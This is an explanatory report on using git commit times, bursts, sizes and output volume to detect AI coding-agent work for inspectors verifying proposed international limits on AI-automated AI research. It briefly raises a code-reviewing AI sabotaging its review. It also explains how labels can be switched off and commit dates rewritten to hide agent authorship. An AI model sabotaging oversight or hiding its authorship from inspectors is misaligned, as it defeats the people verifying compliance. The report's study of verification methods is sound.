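# Commit timing, bursts and code output as evidence of AI agent work

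## Why would an inspector study commit statistics, and what does a repository record?

A software project keeps its source code in a repository, which holds the files and the history of every change to them. Most projects manage that history with a program called git. When a programmer records a set of changes, git makes a commit, which includes an author's name, a message and two dates. Since 2025 a growing number of commits have come from coding agents, AI systems such as Claude Code and GitHub Copilot that read a repository, edit files, run tests and commit the result with little human input.

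Commit statistics describe the hours at which changes arrive, how they cluster, how large they are, and how much code they add up to across thousands of these records. Software researchers use them to study how people work. They may also help check compliance with international agreements on AI. Some proposals would limit AI research that AI systems carry out themselves, and an inspector enforcing such a limit would need to know whether people or agents wrote a lab's code. The lab's commit history is an obvious source of evidence because the lab already keeps it.

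### What the proposed agreements would restrict

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people until someone can do it safely. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

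Limits on hardware become less effective over time because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²². The draft therefore restricts research too. Its Article VIII covers research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would divide this research into a controlled class, which states monitor, and a prohibited class. The verification measures suggested in Article IX are interviews with researchers, tracking of their employment, and auditors from the US and China embedded in high-risk organisations.

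Under this draft, an improved training algorithm would break the rule whether an engineer or an agent wrote it, so an inspector would mainly care about what the code does.

Other proposals do make authorship matter. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed letting companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. At the extreme, the government could ban AI from that work altogether. The proposal is for US law, though its authors hope to extend such rules abroad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a deal with China that includes a speed limit on using AI to automate AI development, according to Institute for Law and AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. In *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), the civil-society groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments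 to limit such automation, usually called recursive self-improvement. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, so they would need a way to check on one another, by the reasoning in Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Under a complete ban like this, using an agent to write code is itself the violation. Agent authorship alone doesn't violate the nine-month rule, so the inspector would have to answer the much more specific question of which model wrote the code.

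Either rule would take effect after labs had already come to depend on AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic's figures for August 2026 have its model Claude leading 26% of the company's research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. An inspector would therefore have to check whether agent work had stopped at labs that were relying on it. The treaty would also have to define how much help from a model is too much. Jackson addresses a version of this problem in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, which discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. A commit's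 author field does not record how much a model helped.

### Where commit statistics would fit

Earlier work on verification was mostly about hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that a model evaluation is authentic. Research is harder to detect by monitoring hardware because it can require few chips. By one estimate, about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s provide.

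That estimate appears in a more recent survey focused on research itself, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which lists 28 candidate mechanisms. Eight concern covert projects and include whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities. Five check what declared chips are doing, and three aim to keep dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading.

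Scher ranks AI-assisted code review as the top priority for declared organisations. An AI system would screen all production and research code at a high-risk organisation and flag possible restricted research. It might also read experiment logs and research documents, and it could report only the findings relevant to compliance, which would keep the lab's trade secrets from the human inspectors. The difficulties are that outsiders have to confirm that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewing model has to be competent, hard to trick, and not itself engaged in sabotage. Scher's example of a finding is that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm, and the review has no step for deciding who or what wrote the code.

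According to the same paper, AI research is likely to be automated, and AI systems may do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. Scher thinks models are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but that monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and moral objections. Under the paper's proposals, classifiers would check the prompts and outputs of models on monitored chips, and chips might run only approved models. Developers might also have to avoid building models capable of AI research at all, for instance by keeping code to 5% of the training data.

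The 28 mechanisms do not include commit statistics, and Scher does not discuss the timing, size or volume of commits anywhere. The closest item is recordkeeping, under which labs would keep "code changes" and other documents for inspectors to request. In one variant, labs would enter their code in a cryptographically signed ledger.

Commit statistics are still worth examining. A classifier on monitored chips can catch only the agents that run on those chips, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, partly because models could write code there unobserved. If a declared lab then brought that code into its own repository, it would leave commits behind, and an inspector could look for signs of agent work without finding the machine that did it. Commit times and line counts are also less sensitive than most of what an inspector might ask for, since they reveal far less than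 the code. An odd pattern in them would be a reason to ask questions, but it would not prove that agents wrote the code.

### What git stores

Suppose an engineer called Mara Lindqvist fixes a fault in a training program. Git could display her (invented) commit like this:

```
commit 7c1e09b
Author:     Mara Lindqvist <mara@lab.example>
AuthorDate: Tue Mar 10 23:47:12 2026 +0100
Commit:     Mara Lindqvist <mara@lab.example>
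CommitDate: Wed Mar 11 09:05:40 2026 +0100

    Fix loss scaling when gradients overflow

 train/optimizer.py      | 41 ++++++++++++++++-----
 tests/test_optimizer.py | 22 +++++++++++
 2 files changed, 55 insertions(+), 8 deletions(-)
```

The author date is when she first recorded the change, late on Tuesday evening. The committer date is when the commit took its present form. They differ here because she reworded the message the next morning, and git updated the committer date but kept the author date. The same happens when a programmer rebases a commit, which means moving it on top of colleagues' newer work. A count of night commits would therefore include this one only if it used author dates.

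The "+0100" is the time zone, one hour ahead of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Without it, an analyst could not tell an evening in Stockholm from an afternoon in San Francisco. By default, git takes the time and zone from the computer that makes the commit, so an agent on a cloud server set to UTC will record "+0000" wherever the person who gave it the task is. Whoever makes a commit can also set both dates to any value, or rewrite them afterwards.

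Each Git commit stores a snapshot of the files and a pointer to the preceding commit. Git calculates the line counts at the bottom by comparing the two snapshots when requested. A line that moves to another file normally counts as one deletion and one insertion, and automatically reformatting the whole project can produce higher line counts than months of careful work. The record doesn't show how much effort a change took, so it would look the same whether Lindqvist had spent a week on those 55 lines or a model had written them in a minute while she watched.

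On a team, Lindqvist would usually change the main version of the code through a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one or more commits, and a colleague would review it. If her pull request contains nine commits spread over three days, an ordinary merge adds all nine to the main history with their dates. A squash merge replaces them with a single commit that holds the combined change and the time of merging, so the main history shows one large change at one time instead of nine modest changes over three days. If the team always squash merges mid-morning, the main history won't show that she committed code late in the evening.

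An inspector would have to learn how a lab merges code before interpreting its commit statistics. In public projects, a researcher can often recover the original commits from the pull request. In a private lab, recovering them depends on what the lab has kept, and quick experimental code may never be committed. If the lab uses git, the record otherwise has the same format as a public project's.

### Why agent labels are not enough

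Many agents identify themselves with an agent label, an explicit mark that an agent took part. Usually, the agent either commits from its own bot account, which appears in the author field, or adds a line to the commit message, such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude", which GitHub treats as naming an additional author. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for the names of well-known agents and classed every other commit as non-agent.

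Identifying agent commits by their labels is the weak step. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 public repositories for *Agent or Human?* and found labels for five agents, but they had to leave out OpenAI's Codex because their rules could not identify its commits. Labels also depend on settings. Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and Cursor lets users or administrators turn its attribution off. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so a rise or fall in labelled commits may reflect only a software update.

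The absence of an agent label does not establish that a person wrote the code. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. None of its commits carried an agent label. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, but the contributor said AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the available evidence does not show which account is correct. They also cite a check of 6,618 pull requests that a research dataset had classed as human work, which found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of them.

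A pull request labeled as an agent's work can also contain human work. The label does not identify who wrote each commit, and people often revise an agent's code. In one study of pull requests made with Claude Code, 45.1% of the merged ones had undergone further changes.

Most open-source developers have no strong reason to hide their tools, but a lab under a ban would. An administrator could remove some labels across the whole organisation by changing a single setting. Any label that remained would still be good evidence of agent work, since the lab would gain nothing by forging it, but a lack of labels would be very weak evidence that no agents were used. Horikawa and colleagues advise treating the number of labelled commits as a lower bound on agent activity, and nobody knows how much higher the true figure is.

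### Four patterns that need no label

An inspector who cannot rely on labels has to look for statistical signatures, which are patterns that differ between agent and human work. Four quantities are candidates, each with a naive expectation based on how agents operate rather than on measurements.

The simplest statistic is the hour of day at which commits are made. People sleep and take weekends off, but software does not need to, so an inspector would expect agents to commit evenly around the clock. Lindqvist's commit would count towards the 23:00 hour, or towards 09:00 if the analyst used the committer date.

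Clustering concerns the gaps between commits. An agent can finish a step in minutes, and a lab can run many agents at once. Naively, we would expect commits to come in dense bursts during a task, with far shorter gaps than a person would leave, and then to stop until the next task.

The third quantity is the size of each change, in lines or files. A model writes much faster than anyone can type, so its commits should be larger. Squash merging matters a lot when comparing sizes, because it makes everyone's commits larger.

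Total output compares the amount of code the whole lab produces with the number of people it employs. If agents do the work, an inspector would expect more code than the declared staff could plausibly have written. Total output is the only one of the four that needs a fact from outside the repository, and the comparison is meaningless without an accurate headcount.

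## What daily and weekly rhythm do human developers leave in their commits?

Researchers began studying the hours of commits well before coding agents existed, mostly to find signs of overwork. An inspector can use their data from the 2010s as a human baseline for deciding whether a lab commits at strange hours, because the data contain no work by coding agents.

### Office hours in 87 projects

In *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?*, Claes, Mäntylä and colleagues (2018) analysed more than 700,000 commits from 87 software projects. Eighty-six were open-source projects at Mozilla, which pays Firefox's core engineers, or at the Apache Foundation, which supports projects without paying their developers. The other was a Finnish software company's product, with about 22,000 commits by nine developers.

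In all three settings, commits were rarest at night, rose through the morning, dipped at lunch and began to fall at about 4 pm. The lunch dip at the Finnish company came at 11 am, an hour earlier than at Mozilla and Apache, and the company's staff confirmed that they ate then. Weekends had far fewer commits than weekdays. Some people did work at night, when hourly commits were roughly 29% of the daytime peak at Mozilla and 25% at Apache.

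Claes and colleagues measured each project's office hours by finding its busiest eight hours, rather than assuming that everyone works nine to five. For every clock time at which a project had a weekday commit, they counted the weekday commits in the next eight hours, then kept the start time with the highest count. The median start time was 10:03, and 69 of the 87 projects had start times between 9:00 and 10:59.

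On average, this window held only 60% of a project's commits, so the off-hours share (commits outside usual working hours) was about 40% in projects that people wrote by hand. The share inside the window ranged from 31% to 91% across projects, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Adding an hour at each end raised the average to 68%.

Software that committed at a constant rate all week would make about 24% of its commits in such a window, because five eight-hour days are 40 of the week's 168 hours. The average project is far above 24%, but the least regular one is only seven percentage points above it, so a high off-hours share alone would be weak evidence of agent work.

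A commit shows when someone recorded a change, which may be hours after they wrote it. Claes and colleagues checked how much this matters by comparing the Finnish company's commits with its chat logs. The two had a correlation of 0.74, and the eight-hour windows calculated from them started 15 minutes apart. An inspector could make the same comparison at a lab. If commits under an engineer's name often arrived while she was offline, it would be reasonable to ask what had made them.

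Keystrokes are a more direct record of work than commits, and they also follow a daily rhythm. In *Morning or Evening?* (2021), Zavgorodniaia, Shrestha and colleagues logged about 31 million keystrokes from 837 students on introductory programming courses in the US and Finland. They sorted the students into four groups by time of day and found very similar groups in both countries. The morning group was busiest from 10 am to 3 pm and the evening group from 8 pm to 11 pm. They found little support for the stereotype that programmers are night owls. But students keep different schedules from lab staff, and the researchers chose four groups partly to match earlier work on sleep.

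### How much people differ

Because a project's total can hide very different individual habits, Claes and colleagues looked separately at the 1,108 most active developers. Each had made at least 95 commits, and together they had made 88% of all commits. The researchers calculated the share of each developer's commits that fell in each of the week's 168 hours, then applied k-means clustering, a method that sorts similar profiles into a chosen number of groups. They tried two to seven groups and settled on three, because using more mostly added small, noisy groups.

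Two of the three groups, which together included 66% of the developers, kept office hours on schedules about an hour apart. The other third committed mostly between noon and midnight, on weekends as well as weekdays. Developers and projects that did a lot of evening work also tended to do a lot of weekend work (correlation 0.62 for developers and 0.77 for projects), so an inspector shouldn't treat the two as independent evidence.

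Part of the difference comes from whether developers are paid. For Firefox, the researchers looked up the 278 most active developers online to see which ones Mozilla employed, then clustered them by how they divided their week.

| Firefox group | Developers | Busiest eight hours | Commits in that window | Paid by Mozilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office hours | 101 | 10:00–18:00 | 72% | 90% |
| Mixed hours | 131 | 10:00–18:00 | 53% | 88% |
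| Evenings and weekends | 46 | 15:15–23:15 | 34% | 50% |

Only a tenth of the paid developers were in the evening and weekend group, compared with almost half of the unpaid ones. But half of the paid developers were in the mixed group, which made nearly as many commits outside the window as inside it. Seniority made no clear difference.

Developers at the Finnish company kept stricter hours than those on any of the open-source projects and did very little work in the evening. A private AI lab also pays its staff, so its commit times may look more like this company's than Firefox's, but nine developers at one firm are weak evidence for that. Claes and colleagues say they would need more closed-source projects to describe the industry.

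A larger study of company code found a similar split, although it too covers only public repositories. *Understanding Work Rhythms in Software Development and Their Effects on Technical Performance* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024) uses about 1.3 million commits by 7,509 developers, collected in May 2019 from the repositories of 110 organisations, including Google, Facebook, Alibaba and SAP. In local time, 64% of the developers worked roughly nine to five on weekdays. Another 25% committed from 9 am until midnight and also at weekends, and 7% worked mainly on weekday nights and at weekends.

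The last 3% spread their commits over almost every hour of the weekday, as one might naively expect an agent to do. In a company with 1,000 such developers, a rule that flagged flat weekday profiles would flag about 30 of them even if nobody used agents. Some of the 3% may have been automated accounts, since Zhang and colleagues chose developers by their number of commits and don't describe removing such accounts. Even so, anyone using the rule would need a second source of evidence before acting on it.

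Working hours also vary with the organisation's location. Nine-to-five developers made up 73% of those working on European organisations' repositories, 65% on American ones and 57% on Chinese ones. A treaty inspector who applied an American baseline to a Chinese lab would flag too much evening work as suspicious.

Commits may fall outside office hours more often in some fields than in others. *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries* (2024) sorted 7,640 contributors to machine-learning projects by when they usually committed. Nearly half worked mainly outside 8 am to 6 pm local time. The proportion was about the same for core contributors (a median of 12 or 13 commits each) and occasional ones (a median of one). Many people contribute to such libraries in their spare time, so the figure is weak evidence of the hours that salaried researchers in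 the same field work.

### Three offices in one plot

These baselines depend on local time. Suppose a lab has offices in San Francisco, London and Singapore, which are eight hours apart in winter. On a weekday each office makes 300 commits, 240 of them between 10:00 and 18:00 local time and the other 60 spread evenly over the remaining sixteen hours. An analyst who plots all 900 in UTC would see the offices' busy periods laid end to end:

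| Office | 10:00–18:00 local time, in UTC | Commits per hour in that window | Commits per hour otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 02:00–10:00 | 30 | 3.75 |
| London | 10:00–18:00 | 30 | 3.75 |
| San Francisco | 18:00–02:00 | 30 | 3.75 |

Each office makes 80% of its weekday commits during its own office hours. But at any moment one office is busy and two are quiet, so the lab as a whole makes 30 + 3.75 + 3.75 = 37.5 commits an hour around the clock. Its busiest eight-hour window therefore holds a third of the weekday's commits, the same share that a machine running at a constant rate would produce.

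In real offices, this line would not be perfectly flat, because people stop for lunch and slow down in the late afternoon. A plot of the whole week would also show a weekend lull, even though a plot of the average weekday looks continuous. The San Francisco office finishes its Friday at 02:00 UTC on Saturday, and the Singapore office starts its Monday at 02:00 UTC on Monday, so all three offices are outside their working hours for 48 hours.

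In *Timezone and Time-of-Day Variance in GitHub Teams*, Devanbu, Kudigrama and colleagues (2017) measured how much time zones spread out the commits of 223 real projects. They used circular variance, because ordinary variance treats 11 pm and 1 am as 22 hours apart. This method represents each commit as an arrow of length one pointing to its time on a 24-hour clock face. The more the commits bunch together, the longer the average of these arrows. Circular variance is one minus the length of the average arrow, so it runs from 0, when every commit comes at the same time of day, to 1, when the arrows cancel out.

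The median project had a circular variance of 0.52 in UTC. The researchers' statistical model explained 48% of the variation between projects, with the spread of time zones and the number of contributors carrying almost equal weight. A large team in one city can therefore look as dispersed as a small team on several continents, because its members keep different hours. The invented three-office lab would score exactly 1, however strictly each office keeps its hours, because three identical patterns set eight hours apart always cancel. So high circular variance in UTC is not evidence that any one person or machine works around the clock.

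An analyst can usually undo the mixing, because git stores each commit's offset from UTC. Converting every commit to local time before adding them up would put all three offices back in a 10:00–18:00 window. *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions* (Rossi, 2022) analyzed 2.2 billion public commits, using these offsets along with names and email domains to place developers in world regions.

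A commit's time zone offset is sometimes missing or wrong. Zhang and colleagues discarded the 9% of their commits that had no time zone. Claes and colleagues ignored each Apache project's history before its first commit with a zone other than UTC, because older systems had often lost the information. Devanbu and colleagues warn that when someone works on a remote machine, their commits may record that machine's zone. Working on remote machines is probably common at AI labs, whose experiments run on large clusters of servers.

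Plotting each person separately helps when the time zone offsets are unreliable. If Mara Lindqvist, the invented engineer in Stockholm, made all her commits through a server set to UTC, her winter working day would appear to start an hour early, but it would still have a lunch dip and a long gap at night. A colleague in Singapore would show a similar pattern, shifted by eight hours. The analyst can run the eight-hour search on each person's commits and compare the shares without knowing where anyone lives. Travel and clock changes blur the result a little, but shared accounts or an agent that commits under its user's name can make it unusable. If the lab squash merges, the analysis also requires that it kept the original commits.

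### Working hours at AI labs

The published baselines come mainly from open-source projects, and staff at AI labs appear to work much longer hours. In October 2025, Olson and Bobrowsky reported in *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* that top researchers and executives at the biggest labs regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. Some OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the BBC that major development pushes could involve working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026). One former OpenAI employee said they worked at least 70 hours most weeks and went in at weekends to catch up or check that nothing had broken. Meta workers described late nights and weekend shifts.

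In February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on the company's Gemini models that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity (Fortune, 2025). Orosz (2025) says in *The Pulse #142* that weeks of 80 hours or more, including weekends, are becoming normal at AI startups. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) cites spending data from Ramp, a corporate card company, showing a jump in weekend takeaway orders in San Francisco that year.

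Most of this evidence comes from what people told reporters, who tend to write about the extremes. A lab's top researchers may work far longer hours than its typical engineer, and takeaway orders don't show who was writing code. There appears to be no public study of commit times inside a frontier AI lab. If a lab published its recent commit times, they would include a lot of agent work.

Such weeks would lower the share of commits that fall in the eight-hour window. Suppose an engineer works all 40 office hours and commits at a steady rate whenever she is working. Her window would hold 67% of her commits (40/60) in a 60-hour week, 44% in a 90-hour week and 40% in a 100-hour week. The last two shares are below the 60% average in Claes and colleagues' projects, so an inspector using that average as a cutoff would wrongly suspect the hardest-working people. Even 40% is well above the 24% expected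 from constant activity.

The nightly gap should be more reliable than the window share, because even a 100-hour week spread over seven days leaves almost ten hours a day without work. If a person's commits showed no such gap over several months, long hours would be a poor explanation. Finding out whether agents fill the gap requires measuring bots and agents themselves.

Deadlines also shift the pattern. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 92 developers, a third gave deadlines as a reason for overtime and almost as many gave emergencies. *Racing Against the Clock* (2025) found that daily activity around scheduled releases varies between projects. At GitLab, commits spiked just before 63% of deadlines. At Django, a toolkit for building websites, activity leaned slightly towards the days after a deadline, and at Jenkins, a tool for automating software builds, most activity fell outside deadline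 periods. An inspector would need the lab's release calendar to tell a sprint before a model launch from a change in who was doing the work.

### Choosing a baseline

An industry average is not precise enough to detect agents because projects vary too much. Two standard deviations either side of Claes and colleagues' average run from 36% to 84%, so a lab whose window share fell from 80% to 55% in a year would still look ordinary next to other projects, even though something important had changed. Claes and colleagues make the same argument about using timestamps to detect stress. Doing 70% of the work in office hours may be a warning sign in a project that used to do 90%, but normal in another. They conclude that each individual needs their own baseline, and the same reasoning applies to agents.

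The best comparison is therefore between each person's commit times and their own earlier ones at the same lab, in local time. This removes most of the variation from chronotype (a person's natural preference for certain hours), office culture and country. The inspector can then combine the changes across staff to see whether the whole lab's rhythm has shifted.

However, people's habits change even without AI. Claes and colleagues split each project's history in half and compared the off-hours share in the two parts. The share moved by no more than five percentage points in 46 projects, rose by at least that much in 18 and fell by at least that much in 27. At Apache Wicket, a web framework, it rose from 30% to 50%. Outside events can also change many developers' hours at once. McDermott and Hansen (2021), in *Labor Reallocation and Remote Work During COVID-19*, found that the pandemic shifted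 GitHub users' activity towards weekends and hours outside 9 am to 6 pm.

Karyotakis and Talos (2025), in *TGIF*, studied 4,549 GitHub repositories and found that the proportion of night and weekend commits rose slightly but steadily between 2015 and 2024, especially in the early morning. They interpret this as a move to more flexible work. Growth in automated commits could also produce this trend, so the later years are a less certain guide to human habits.

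An inspector would also need enough data. For a person with 95 commits and a true window share of 60%, chance alone gives the measured share a margin of error of about ten points either way, and more if the commits come in clusters. A few weeks of history is also too little for a whole repository. *From Commits to Confidence* (2025) tested 100 repositories for stable commit rhythms and found them in only 2% at the daily scale, 29% at the weekly and 50% at the monthly. Half had no stable rhythm at any of these scales. Comparing several months with the same months of an earlier year would be safer than comparing one week with the week before.

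The hardest requirement to meet is a baseline of commits made without AI agents. Leading labs already report that AI writes most of their new code, so a baseline from 2026 would count agent work as normal human behaviour. The inspector would want commits from before 2025, but developers who joined a lab after that have none there. Their public commits from an earlier job would be a poor substitute, because working hours depend on the workplace as well as the person.

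For those people, the inspector would have to use colleagues with similar jobs in the same office for comparison, or the industry range as an outer limit. None of the 87 projects that Claes and colleagues studied had a window share below 31%. If a lab's share were close to 24% after conversion to local time, it would be below all of them, and the inspector could reasonably ask for an explanation without knowing anything about the lab's past.

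## Do bots and agents commit around the clock?

Most ordinary bots, which offered an early test of whether agents would commit at a constant rate, did not spread their commits evenly over the day. If agents did, a lab that switched to them would see its commits shift from office hours towards an even spread.

Dey, Mousavi and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting and Characterizing Bots that Commit Code*, studied bots that commit automatically by following fixed rules, the kind that existed before coding agents. They searched a 2019 collection of about 1.7 billion public commits for authors with "bot" as a separate word in their name or email address, checked the matches by hand and identified 13,150 bots. Only 454 of them had made more than 1,000 commits. Three of the researchers sorted these by eye, using plots of each bot's commits by time of day, and a fourth settled the ambiguous cases.

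| Daily pattern | Share of the 454 bots | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost continuous | 22% | Currency bot, which collects exchange rates every hour |
| Human working hours | 36% | Pure bot, which acts on pull requests when people open them |
| Fixed times | 28% | Paper.js Bot, which rebuilds a website once a day |
| No clear class | 14% | Nur a Bot, which does two different jobs for a software catalogue |

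The largest class of bots was active during the hours people work, because people triggered its tasks. A pure bot can run at any hour, but it has nothing to do at 4 am unless someone opens a pull request then. Even in the "almost continuous" class, some bots were inactive for a few hours in a row.

Dey and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the 13,150 bots from the same number of people. They started with 20 features and dropped those that added little, which left six, all based on the files and projects an author had worked on. Time of day was not an important predictor. Without it, the classifier still scored a random bot above a random person 89% of the time.

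This is weaker evidence against using commit timing than it seems. The median bot had made only 2 commits, compared with 4 for the median person, and two commits are too few to show a daily rhythm. Dey and colleagues suggest that many of the bots were experiments, or the same bot under a slightly different name. An agent that makes thousands of commits would provide much more timing data.

*BotHawk* (Bi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a later study of bots, tested 17 features on 19,779 GitHub accounts and also found that the most informative were followers, repositories and tags, rather than timing. Follower counts would be of little use inside a private lab.

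### What starts a coding agent

A coding agent can do far more than Pure bot, but when it commits should also depend on what starts it. A lab could use agents in at least three ways.

A supervised agent works while a person is available to direct it. Mara Lindqvist, the invented engineer, asks an agent to repair a failing test, answers its questions, reads the result and gives it another task. When she goes to lunch, the agent soon runs out of things to do, so its commits should closely follow her working hours.

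A developer gives an overnight agent a long task just before she leaves work. The agent may commit at 2 am, when she would almost never commit, and it may stop well before morning if it finishes or gets stuck.

An agent that starts automatically can work when nobody is present. A schedule could start it at 3 am every night, which would produce a spike like Paper.js Bot's, or every ten minutes, which would look nearly continuous. An event such as a failed test could also start it, and it would then work whenever those events happened. If the engineers' commits break the tests, the agent will mostly work during their working hours.

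A person usually starts a commercial coding agent's work. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers assign Copilot an issue (a written bug report or request), while Devin can take work through a web page or Slack. Developers start Codex, Cursor and Claude Code from a terminal, a code editor or a programming interface (API), and the API also lets other software start them.

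*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) measured what started 635,886 sessions collected from GitHub's cloud agent service between May 2025 and September 2026. Copilot's agent ran nearly all of them. Comments and reviews on pull requests started 42% of the sessions, and assigned issues started 18%. Another 19% started with prompts that developers entered on GitHub's website, in its mobile app, in a code editor or on the command line. Failed automated workflows started 1.9%, and security, quality or coverage alerts started 0.3%. Scheduled runs made up at most 0.1%.

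Another 10.8% came through GitHub's API, Copilot's chat or links to tools such as Slack, and software may have started some of those. If people made all the remaining requests, software started between 2% and 13% of the sessions.

Those sessions ran in popular public repositories on GitHub's own servers. A private lab could run agents on its own machines with its own scheduler, so its share of automatic starts could be much higher. Anthropic may be moving in that direction. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes AI adoption as a series of steps and puts Anthropic "on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At step 4, hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people monitor only the exceptions. Agents started this way would not need to start during working hours.

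### How agents' activity changes over the day

There appears to be no published breakdown of coding agents' commits by hour and weekday. Horikawa and colleagues summarised the hour, weekday and weekend of agent and human commits across 1,226 repositories, but their paper gives no timing figures. They also left dates and times out of their detectors, so the paper doesn't show whether agents and humans commit at different hours. They released the identifiers of all 7.8 million commits, so another researcher could look up when the commits were made and compare them.

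*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), which looked at AI use more broadly, found that off-hours activity at one company rose slightly, from 7% to 11%, after developers adopted AI.

The best evidence on agents themselves comes from the companies that run them, whose servers log every request to a model. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of requests to a large platform whose agents do coding, testing, data analysis and office work. People started 64% of the tasks, and these followed the working day. The other 36% started automatically and were spread more evenly over 24 hours.

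Overall, the platform's activity still followed a human daily pattern. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level. In the projects that Claes and colleagues studied, people's hourly commits at night were 25% to 29% of the peak. One study counts requests and the other counts commits, and they define night and day differently, but relative to daytime, the agent platform was not busier at night than human programmers were.

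This was true even though more than a third of the tasks started automatically, partly because those tasks were smaller. The busiest tenth of them made at least 5 requests each, compared with at least 12 for the busiest tenth of the tasks that people started. Many also repeated at short intervals, and 88% of recurring tasks belonged to groups that typically ran at least once every 30 minutes. A task that checks for new messages every half hour would make many requests without producing a commit.

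Overnight work also seems to have been rare on this platform. Of the tasks that people started, 99% were active for less than 25 minutes, so an agent started at 6 pm had almost always stopped by 6:30. Its commits would be hard to distinguish from those of a person working slightly late.

Coding services also show signs of human schedules. *SMetric* (2026) reports that use of a commercial coding agent peaks from 10:00 to 12:00, when many office workers are busiest. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 coding-agent sessions over 24 hours, plus sessions from two other applications, and found that the sessions spent far more time idle than running. This is partly because agents wait for people to think or approve a step. An agent that needs approval at 7 pm may wait until the next morning.

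Frontier labs use agents more heavily than most customers do. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long OpenAI employees ran Codex, the company's own agent. On 11 June 2026, the median employee's agents ran for a combined 2.5 hours, and they conclude that typical use had not become "around-the-clock". But at the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since early April.

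The published figures don't show whether a total of 71 hours means three agents running day and night or nine running through an eight-hour day. They also leave out non-interactive runs, such as those a batch script starts, and these are probably the most likely to happen at night. With growth this fast, the June figures may already be too low.

Most coding agents that people use today probably belong with Pure bot, among the bots that commit during the hours people work. Agents that run overnight or start automatically are exceptions, and no public figures show how much of a frontier lab's work they do.

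### Measuring the daily pattern

An inspector could summarise commit hours with the share of commits made outside working hours, the entropy of the 24-hour distribution or the longest daily period without commits. All three need local times, so the inspector would have to match commits that an agent recorded in UTC to the office of the person who started the agent.

The off-hours share, defined here as the fraction of commits outside the busiest eight-hour weekday window, averages about 40% in human projects. It would be 76% for an agent that committed evenly all week and 67% for one that committed evenly from Monday to Friday only. The measure is easy to explain and calculate, but it ignores when in the off-hours the commits happen. Someone who works every evening until 11 pm could have the same share as someone whose agent commits at 4 am.

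Entropy measures how evenly the commits are spread over the hours of the day. If *p*ₕ is the fraction of commits in hour *h*, then

$$H = -\sum_{h=0}^{23} p_h \log_2 p_h$$

The entropy is 0 when every commit falls in the same hour and log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits, when all 24 hours are equally busy. Dividing by 4.58 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses this normalised version as a sign of automated posting, on the grounds that people, unlike software, are largely absent overnight.

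Entropy doesn't separate people from machines very well, though. A project that makes 60% of its commits in eight hours and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining sixteen has a normalised entropy of 0.95, because many small hourly shares add up. A perfectly even machine would score 1, so a large difference in behaviour becomes a small difference in the measure. Small samples make this worse, because with only 95 commits, random unevenness would lower even the machine's expected score to about 0.96.

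Agents can also have very low entropy. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) calculated it for the 20 most active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their entropies ranged from 0.89 to 4.56 bits, or 0.19 to 0.99 on the normalised scale, and several agents did most of their posting within two to six hours. Posts aren't commits, and some agents may have had few posts, since the minimum for inclusion was 20 posts and comments over at least 24 hours. Still, a rule based on high entropy would have missed many of these agents.

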